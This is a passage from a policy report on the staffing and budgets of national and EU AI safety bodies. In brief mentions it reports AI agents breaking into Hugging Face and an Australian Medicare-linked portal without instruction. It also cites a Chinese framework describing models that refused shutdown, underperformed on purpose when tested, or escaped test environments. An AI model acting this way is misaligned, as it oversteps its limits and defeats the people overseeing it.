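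Other accounts give the safety unit slightly fewer staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, reports 37 officials. These counts may leave out people on short contracts or on loan. "About 40" is close enough for the entry, and should be read as a headcount, not full-time equivalents.

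The compliance unit belongs in the broad count because it is part of a regulator that also covers copyright, transparency and other matters. The unit's roughly 30 people may well spend some of their time on frontier models.

Three reports of planned hiring at the AI Office probably overlap. Politis reported the 40 posts for 2027. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* said in July that the office was adding 38 people. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans for 53, some of them to run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can try out AI products under supervision. The three figures add up to about 130 new posts, nearly as many as the office has now, but the overlap probably makes that total too high.

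### The office's money

The figure usually cited for the EU AI Office is €46.5 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million that AISI began with, so it is more likely to be a starting sum than an annual budget. It also covers the whole office, so it can't be used as yearly spending on safety in either count.

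Salaries give a rough idea of what the safety unit costs. Transformer found recent job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, so 40 people would cost between $2.2 million and $4.8 million a year in pay. Pensions, offices, computing and outside contracts would add to this, and for a body that tests models, computing and contracts could exceed the payroll.

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth up to about €9 million in total for technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose models, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. This is closer to safety spending than anything else in the office's finances, but the maximum gives little indication of spending in any single year. The narrow count can list it beside the safety unit without adding it to an annual total.

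The EU's research money is harder to classify. GenAI4EU, one of the office's initiatives, supports new uses of AI in 14 industrial sectors and in public services, so it belongs in neither count. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, also funds work on "trustworthy" AI. That term covers the accuracy and fairness of ordinary products as well as the dangers of frontier models, and only grants for work on those dangers would qualify for the broad count.

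### Whether 40 people are enough

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, has argued since 2024 that the office is too small. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he wrote that only about 30 of its 85 staff were working on the Act, although negotiators had been promised 80 additional people a year earlier. He wanted more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. Those units now have 71, about a third of that, and filling all the posts planned for 2027 would bring the total to about 111.

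Others have proposed lower targets. The researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which cites his estimate, says the work will probably require more than 150. Eight think tanks asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). None of these numbers comes with a public calculation of how many people it takes to supervise one company or test one model, so they are better evidence of the direction of expert opinion than of how many people are needed.

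The AI Office has struggled to fill even the posts it has. Its pay is good by most European standards, and EU staff pay little tax, but its pay scales are rigid, and technical workers at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had around 250 staff by August 2025, and at least two people had left the AI Office for it that year.

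The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, mostly in telecoms and technology funding, but no direct background in AI safety. The office did hire some specialists early on, including researchers from Oxford and AISI.

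The Commission responds that the office is growing and does not have to do everything itself. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen also said that companies would have to answer requests from August.

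Legal powers let a small staff do more. The office can require a company to produce its own test results and to bring in outside testers at the company's expense, while AISI has to do much of its testing itself. But someone still has to check what the company sends. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. This is the more serious of the criticisms. A request for information takes the office little work, but an evaluation with access to a model's weights would need staff with the expertise to use them, and the office has not yet announced its first such evaluation.

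A small staff also has to choose between risks. In August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks were in the headlines. Following her advice would leave fewer people to work on those two risks, which are central to this count. In November, she was elected co-chair of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

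### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, and most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, who also advises AISI's Alignment Project.

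The panel can prompt enforcement by sending the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, after which the office can evaluate the model concerned. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Commission may appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, without the call for applications that other experts go through.

The panel also gives the office access to people it could not employ, since the office's staff must be EU citizens and the panel includes Americans, Canadians, Britons and Australians. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor on the panel, has also become the office's chief scientific adviser.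 Applications for that post had closed in December 2024.

These 60 people are part-time advisers. Adding them to the office's staff would more than double the safety unit's apparent size, so the count lists them in a note under the AI Office instead.

### National bodies

The AI Act gives national authorities only a small role in overseeing frontier models. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that a software company builds on someone else's model. Every member state has to name at least one authority. Listing them all would add dozens of entries to the broad count, though they do hardly any work on the most capable models.

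France's INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, is the national body closest to a testing institute. The French government set it up in January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Its tasks are to analyse systemic risks that affect national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate models' performance and reliability. Both INESIA and the EU itself take part in the international network of institutes.

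INESIA is an arrangement between existing organisations and has no legal personality. Its members are ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, the national testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. Its staff and money therefore come from its members, whose budgets mostly pay for other things.

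This makes INESIA a borderline case under the rule that a body must have its own staff or money. The Super Intelligence Force also has neither, but it is a committee of senior officials, whereas INESIA's members employ engineers who have taken part in the network's joint tests of models. The narrow count therefore includes INESIA and lists its size as unknown.

Germany divides its public work on AI between agencies with much wider duties. The Federal Office for Information Security studies attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI, which is relevant to misuse risk. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, to handle supervision under the AI Act. Because neither agency is a dedicated programme, their AI work is included in the broad count but not the narrow one.

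Spain moved earlier than most member states, creating a separate agency, AESIA, by decree in 2023. The agency began work in A Coruña in 2024. It supervises AI products under the Act, advises companies on how to comply and helps them test products under supervision. Much of its enforcement work has yet to begin because the EU has postponed until December 2027 the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in recruitment and education.

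Spain's AESIA is a market regulator, so it belongs in the broad count, although like AISI it deals only with AI and has its own staff and budget. Its staff and budget are for supervising everyday AI products, so they should not be compared with AISI's, and its staff should not be added to the 40 people in Brussels who work on frontier models.

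## Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia have each announced a national AI safety institute. None of these institutes can order a company to hand over a model, and most depend on a larger organisation for offices, staff or money. This makes their size harder to measure than AISI's, because it is often unclear which resources belong to the institute and which to its host. Where an entry below has no figure, the institute's size is unknown.

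Japan's Cabinet Office sorts governments' approaches into three types in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. Britain and the United States build their governments' own ability to test models, while the European Union writes rules for the market. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities to put safety guidance into practice. Japan hopes to combine all three. Companies and public bodies would write tests together, and the government would learn to run them.

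### Japan

The Japanese government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. This was about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it, according to Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). Its secretariat is inside IPA, a public information technology agency under the industry ministry. IPA's English name used to be the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) calls it the Innovation Platform Agency in a July overview.

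The official tasks of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) are to research AI safety, study methods of testing AI, develop standards and work with similar bodies abroad. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency. The mandate meets this report's criteria for inclusion, but much of the resulting work concerns ordinary products. In the year to March 2026, the institute published guides to data quality, handling AI incidents and the role of chief AI officer. It also ran working groups on subjects such as robots and health care, with more than 30 organisations taking part.

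The institute's most technical product is an open-source tool, released in September 2025, that businesses can use to test their AI systems against the institute's guides. It is probably the same tool that Japan's Cabinet Office cites as an example of outsourcing, which automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information. NEC and other contractors built the tool the Cabinet Office cites, and the institute published it under its own name.

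The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI could not build its own tests or evaluate models itself, while bodies abroad were assessing frontier models before release. J-AISI was not checking models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions, and it used the results of Japan's national laboratories without being able to direct their research. The Cabinet Office blamed these weaknesses on a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the institute also has the open-source tool, regardless of who wrote its code.

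Under the plan, which runs to fiscal 2028, J-AISI would first build a testing environment and then evaluate frontier models for misuse, including whether they help people make chemical or biological weapons. The plan also covers deepfakes and copyright, which few other institutes treat as comparable dangers.

To test frontier models before release, J-AISI would also need access to them. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing information about evaluations and developing tools for them, but the main terms listed by the Cabinet Office do not include access to unreleased models. When Anthropic let government bodies test Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only one outside the United States to receive it. Japan's ruling party wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to assess their models before launch, but the institute first has to show it can do the work.

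#### Staff

J-AISI had about 30 staff in early 2026, according to three counts. Mynavi News reports about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also hold other posts, and the Cabinet Office gives a total of 31. If the ten gave half their time to the institute, it would have about 25 full-time equivalents. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, and one of her deputies, Kenji Hiramoto, also ran a centre at IPA.

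Japan plans to expand its institute to 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, to match Britain. Hiring will be hard, as the institute says AI specialists are scarce and civil servants' pay is limited.

The government asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 people for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. Five would work on matters such as safety guidelines for health care and robotics, and three on AI security and national defence. The other five would handle administration, foreign liaison and surveys of how people use AI. Few of the 13 would test models, so the institute's ability to test frontier models depends more on the engineers it is hiring separately.

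#### Money

J-AISI's known funding comes from supplementary budgets, which the Japanese parliament passes in addition to the regular budget. The Cabinet Office puts this funding at ¥380 million for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. Fiscal 2025 ended in March 2026, but much of the work funded by its supplementary budget comes later. One project is scheduled to run until March 2027, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

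At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses in its own comparison, about ¥200 to the pound, the ¥8.8 billion is £44 million, or two-thirds of the British AISI's £66 million a year. Divided among J-AISI's 31 staff, it would be £1.4 million each, more than five times as much as AISI has for each of its roughly 250 staff. Even with 60 staff, J-AISI would have nearly three times as much per person.

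J-AISI therefore has to pass much of the money on. Some of it goes to AIST, a national research institute, for work on the safety of robots that operate alongside people. The rest is for work such as testing Japanese-language output, writing guidelines for AI agents and preparing a dedicated test facility. The narrow count includes the ¥8.8 billion as an upper limit and a one-off sum, because this amount is not a guide to what J-AISI will receive in a normal year.

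Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥502.7 billion for AI in the regular budget for fiscal 2026 (*令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*). Of this, ¥1.1 billion, or about 0.2%, is for "AI governance". The largest item is ¥387.3 billion to develop AI models for robots and other machines. The summary gives no separate sum for J-AISI, although the earlier budget request included a new item for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. IPA may be paying some of the institute's costs from its general grant. The ruling party has asked for stable annual grants, which suggests that J-AISI could not yet rely on them.

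### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after hosting an international AI summit in Seoul. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. Its three research divisions cover safety policy, evaluation and technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

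The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* lists the institute's tasks as leading on safety policy, serving as a centre for experiments and analysis, and researching new risks as AI develops. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed at the launch that it was not a regulator. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that he also promised companies and universities that the institute would keep safety rules from becoming obstacles. That promise may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it may also make the institute hesitate to publish results that hurt their sales.

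South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and gave the institute a legal basis. The OECD lists an AI Safety Institute among the bodies that the Act establishes, but this is the same institute, which had already opened when the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, so it should not be counted twice. The statute makes the institute harder to abolish than the American centre, whose mandate comes from a minister's statement, but it does not make the institute a regulator.

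The institute's current size is unknown. It started with eight people from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. According to an article published a month before the opening, ETRI would contribute ten people and about 20 new posts would follow, which also comes to about 30. These plans date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how many people work there in December 2026.

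The institute's funding is also uncertain. In an interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said he expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026, which he planned to use for more testing and for partnerships with organisations such as the American company Scale AI. Neither count can include this increase because no amount is given.

Kim also told Yoo that safety institutes around the world were shifting their focus from theoretical threats posed by the models themselves to security risks such as malicious use. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. His distinction is now harder to maintain, since loss of control has become a security problem too.

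In October 2026, the Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop over two days. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research, its evaluations of models, and attempts to break the safeguards of "multimodal" models, which handle images or sound as well as text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). Thirty people from the two countries took part. That is a substantial meeting for institutes of this size, but we can't infer from it how many staff either one has.

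### Host budgets and borrowed staff

It is easy to mistake a large agency's staff and budget for those of a small unit inside it. ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute beside six research laboratories, including one for ground and space telecommunications and another for the metaverse. Using ETRI's budget as the institute's would therefore count telecommunications research as AI safety spending. The same mistake is possible with IPA, which also does cybersecurity work and sets standards for digital skills.

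Money that moves between agencies can also be counted more than once. For the Japanese project with the timetable to March 2027, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to the industry ministry, which passes them to IPA in an operating grant. IPA then pays private companies to do much of the work. The same money can therefore appear in four sets of accounts. If the project cost ¥500 million, adding together the Cabinet Office programme, the ministry grant, the IPA project and the companies' public contracts would give a total of ¥2 billion. To avoid this, the count records the money once, under the institute.

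Staff who are on loan or hold two posts can also be counted twice. The Cabinet Office's figure of 31 staff for J-AISI includes people who also have posts at IPA and at RIKEN, a national research laboratory. Those employers may still list them, so adding J-AISI's staff to a total for IPA or RIKEN could count them again. The same applies to the 13 people on loan from ministries. This report counts secondees where they work and notes that people with two posts are part-time.

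Excluding staff paid by other organisations would be just as misleading. By that count, South Korea's institute had almost no researchers on the day it opened, although eight people from ETRI were working there.

Governments' comparisons of foreign institutes do not settle how many staff those institutes have. In its report of 31 March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) gave the American centre about 60 staff. A week later, the Cabinet Office gave it about 30, with a target of 80, and noted that these figures dated from 2024. The lower figure agrees with this report's estimate but adds little support because it is two years old. J-AISI also gave the EU's AI Office about 60 staff, which matches the size of neither the whole office nor its safety unit. Such figures are often copied from older ones, and an institute's own count of its staff is better evidence.

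### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI Safety Institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million in public funding. The institute works on testing models, designing them to be safe, checking AI-generated content and advising on policy.

The S$50 million is a multi-year grant that the government made before the centre became a safety institute. It was partly meant for technologies that share data without exposing personal information, which are useful with or without frontier models. Dividing the grant by a number of years would give a misleading annual budget, so the entry mentions it only in a note. The entry has no staff figure. Counting the university's researchers would give a poor estimate, because many of them teach or work on the centre's other projects.

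Singapore also runs a public contest, the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave. J-AISI took part in the January 2026 round and invited Japanese security companies to join. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government's technology and media agency, organises the contest, so its cost should not be counted in the institute's budget without evidence that the institute pays for it.

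These contests bring in people with different languages and backgrounds, who may find failures that a small team of English-speaking specialists would miss. For the same reason, the institute and its foreign partners have tested models in several languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Japanese, which could let someone get help making a weapon.

The institute meets the criteria for inclusion because it has a mandate, a host that employs researchers, and current work. The narrow count lists its size as unknown.

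### India

India's technology minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office coordinates work at universities and other research bodies. The central office is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to expand the country's AI industry.

The mission's budget is more than ₹10,000 crore (₹100 billion) over five years, and the largest share is for computing power. Counting this budget as the institute's would wrongly make India look like one of the world's biggest spenders on AI safety. The mission has funded university projects on responsible AI, but these cover subjects such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, which have little to do with catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

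Sources disagree about whether India has an institute comparable to AISI. The New York Times article on AISI lists India among the countries that have set up similar bodies. But according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, India was not one of the international network's ten members in July 2026, even though the network had met alongside India's AI summit in February. Joining is a political choice as well as a technical one, so India's absence does not prove that its institute is inactive.

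It is hard to identify anything that belongs to India's institute itself rather than to its partners. France's INESIA also relies on partners, but their engineers have taken part in joint tests of models. There is no comparable evidence for India's hub. Its university projects count as publicly funded research on AI's risks, so the broad count includes India as a research funder of unknown size. India would move to the narrow count if the institute had a central team that tested advanced models.

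### Canada

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024, within the federal industry department. The American centre also used the abbreviation CAISI from June 2025 until it was renamed in 2026, so a document that mentions a CAISI budget or agreement may refer to either body.

The institute's task is to advance the science of AI safety and help the government understand the risks. It funds some of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that pays university scientists, and carries out some through the National Research Council, the government's own laboratory. The scientists who receive its grants are not its staff.

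Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, an average of C$10 million a year. Spending may have been lower at first, while the institute was hiring. The C$50 million was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing rather than safety.

The best-known project with Canadian involvement is the Alignment Project, which the British and Canadian institutes announced in July 2025. The grants CIFAR manages are more typical of the Canadian institute's everyday work. Any Canadian contribution to the Alignment Project that comes from the C$50 million is already counted in the total.

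The narrow count includes an average of C$10 million a year for Canada, but no staff number. It does not reflect any change to this budget in 2026.

### Australia

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with funding of about A$30 million. The institute is part of the federal industry department. Its role is to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it learns with other parts of government, and advise regulators on where the law may need to change. Like its counterparts in the other five countries, it had no power over companies when it started.

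The count includes the A$30 million total but no annual figure or staff number for the institute. Both gaps matter more than they did a year ago because the Australian government now wants the institute to support a regulator.

#### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an old government data portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Other federal and state data collections were also affected.

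The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) describes the target of the breach as a Medicare statistics website, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes it as a health department website. It was not a database of patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information had been compromised, but called the incident completely unacceptable.

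The breach took months to become public. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported in *بعد واقعة مرتبطة بـ OpenAI.. أستراليا تفرض رقابة إلزامية وعقوبات على شركات* that it went undetected until August and that the authorities heard about it only in September. The public learned of it late that month. Some of the delay seems to have occurred within the Australian government, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and text messages that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

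Albanese first responded by emphasising the need for global safeguards. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, pointed out that the incident also exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences and oversight. International rules might have made OpenAI more careful, but they would not have fixed an old portal that Australia was responsible for.

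#### The planned regulator

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and proposed a new regulator for AI safety. The proposal came from this government review, not from the parliamentary inquiry that also followed the breach. It would require frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia to:

- manage serious risks from their models
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
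- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report rogue behaviour by their models quickly

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules. The government was also considering a separate criminal offence of failing to prevent harm from AI, according to Sada El-Balad.

The Australian plan would place duties on companies that do business in the country, and it expressly includes the development stage. It could therefore apply to a model that a company had not released anywhere, as long as the company wanted Australian customers. This could close the gap left by the EU's exemption for research and testing before a model's release. Parliament could still weaken these provisions, and they would be hard to enforce if the evidence was on servers in the United States.

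Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise to the regulator. Companies can currently ignore the institute's conclusions, but under this arrangement those conclusions might lead to a penalty. In their statement, the ministers did not say that the institute itself would carry out the independent evaluations, so companies might be able to hire outside testers.

In the EU, by contrast, one body, the AI Office, both enforces the rules and evaluates models. A separate institute could keep a more cooperative relationship with companies, which may share less with an organisation that can punish them. But if the institute regularly passed its findings to the regulator, companies would soon treat the two as one. Australia would also need specialists in both bodies, and countries with much larger programmes are already struggling to hire them.

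According to iTnews, the ministers' statement expanded the institute's role without giving it more money. The A$30 million predates the breach, so it was not a response to it. If the institute has to help examine every frontier company operating in Australia, that sum will have to cover much more work than the government expected in 2025.

Australia had not yet passed legislation for its planned AI regulator. In their headlines, iTnews correctly wrote that the government was proposing a regulator, and Information Age that it was planning one (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), but Sada El-Balad wrote that Australia was imposing mandatory oversight. The government intended to issue national AI standards by the end of the year, but standards would not by themselves create an operating regulator. This report therefore leaves the regulator out of both counts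 for December 2026.

The Home Affairs department has also ordered every part of government to check its systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. These checks may do more to prevent a repeat of the Medicare breach than a new institute would, but they are not a dedicated programme because they are a one-off and have no staff or funding of their own.

### The entries and other reported institutes

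| Country | Money | Staff | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, as an upper limit | About 30, a third of them with other posts | Narrow count |
| South Korea | No figure | No current figure; plan of 2024 for about 30 | Narrow count, size unknown |
| Singapore | No annual figure; S$50 million grant to the host centre from 2022 | No figure | Narrow count, size unknown |
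| India | No separate figure | No figure | Broad count, size unknown |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | No figure | Narrow count |
| Australia | About A$30 million in total | No figure | Narrow count |
| Australia's planned regulator | No figure | None yet | Neither count |

Of the other countries reported to have an institute, Kenya has the strongest case for being counted, because it belongs to the international network. The network's other nine members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. But membership doesn't prove that an institute has staff or money, so both counts exclude Kenya.

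The New York Times article's list of similar institutes omits Kenya and South Korea but includes China and India. Combining its list with the network's members gives ten countries besides Britain, the same number that Cavanaugh and Camilleri found, though theirs may not be the same ten.

Brazil, Israel and the Gulf states appear on neither list. A national AI strategy or a ministry that promotes AI would not qualify them, even with a large budget, because the mandate must include risk from advanced AI. J-AISI has exchanged views with Malaysia and Malta, but a meeting is even weaker evidence than membership of the network. Each of these countries would need a public unit or fund that meets all four tests to enter either count.

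## China

China's programmes are the hardest to count. Ministries, state laboratories and standards committees share the work on AI risk, and little of it has a published budget. The body that represents China abroad as its AI safety institute does hardly any testing, and most of the bodies that do test models also do other work.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for keeping political criticism out of a chatbot's answers as well as for keeping AI under human control. A programme for AI *anquan* may therefore have little to do with misuse or loss of control, and the only way to tell is to check which risks it covers.

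### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris. Its representatives called it China's version of an AI safety institute, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, and its Chinese name includes the word "network". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists the members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, the China Academy of Information and Communications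 Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, belong to the industry ministry.

CnAISDA appears to have no staff of its own. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended side events there, describes it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues still described a secretariat as a possibility. The people who speak for CnAISDA therefore work for its members. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

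Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and they saw few signs that it would test models in China. It has since hosted a session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, in July 2025, and a workshop for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. After the workshop, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance wrote that the association would continue research on evaluating frontier AI. CnAISDA's members could do that research in their own laboratories, so the statement doesn't show that the association itself has become a testing body.

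### The laboratories that test models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the Chinese work that most resembles AISI's. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's tests of models and its framework for managing frontier risks, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

Beijing has two bodies with similar names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research centre that has evaluated models for safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), launched in September 2024, works like a safety institute for the city, and Singer and colleagues believe it evaluates Chinese models. Its director, Zeng Yi, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Beijing-AISI is not a member of CnAISDA, but Zeng is also a professor at the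 Institute of Automation, which is a member.

It is harder to tell what these laboratories' tests measure. Some Chinese evaluations check for answers that would harm the country's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. A statement that a laboratory "evaluates AI safety" is therefore weak evidence that it works on biological weapons or loss of control.

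CAICT released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The second adds agents, uses in sectors such as energy and finance, and a category for frontier risks. That category includes deception, loss of control and misuse "in dangerous domains", which presumably include biology and chemistry.

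CAICT had not committed to running all of these tests, and the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. Its first results of the year were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT publishes its results without naming the products, so readers cannot tell which companies need to fix their systems. Taking part is also voluntary, since CAICT invites companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

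According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI in a 2025 report but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank was probably CAICT, which issued a report on AI safety governance that year. The same organisation tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

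### The standards committee

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's most detailed official account of AI risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guides the committee's work. TC260 has issued a new version of the framework every September since 2024, each giving more space to frontier risks than the last.

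According to NDTV's *Explained*, TC260 wrote in the first version that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before such behaviour, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 version also added the risk of AI being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

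TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as both a present and a future problem. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. It also warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

The same document lists political and commercial concerns. It includes export controls by "individual countries" among the inherent security risks of AI, because they threaten the supply of chips and software. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews notes that the framework also treats threats to the state's ideology as an AI risk.

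None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects the third to matter anyway, because regulators can judge companies against it. TC260 can also turn parts of it into technical standards. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year included standards for agents and safeguards, but also for personal data and chatbots that imitate people.

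### The internet regulator

Unlike the laboratories and the standards committee, the CAC registers generative AI services before their public release, and its 2023 rules require providers to assess those services for safety. According to Singer and colleagues, the assessments are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content.

Under requirements that took effect in November 2025, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions designed to provoke a forbidden answer, and at least 96% of its training material must count as safe, according to the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Unsafe material includes content about violence, discrimination and subverting the state.

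A test like this would be a poor safeguard against biological weapons even if it included questions about them, because a chatbot that answered one dangerous question in twenty could pass. That failure rate may be acceptable for political censorship, but someone trying to make a pathogen might need only one good answer. The test also checks only what a chatbot says, so it would not show whether an agent might break out of its test environment.

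In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the standard includes tests for loss of control, China will have a binding requirement on a frontier risk, which its registration test does not provide.

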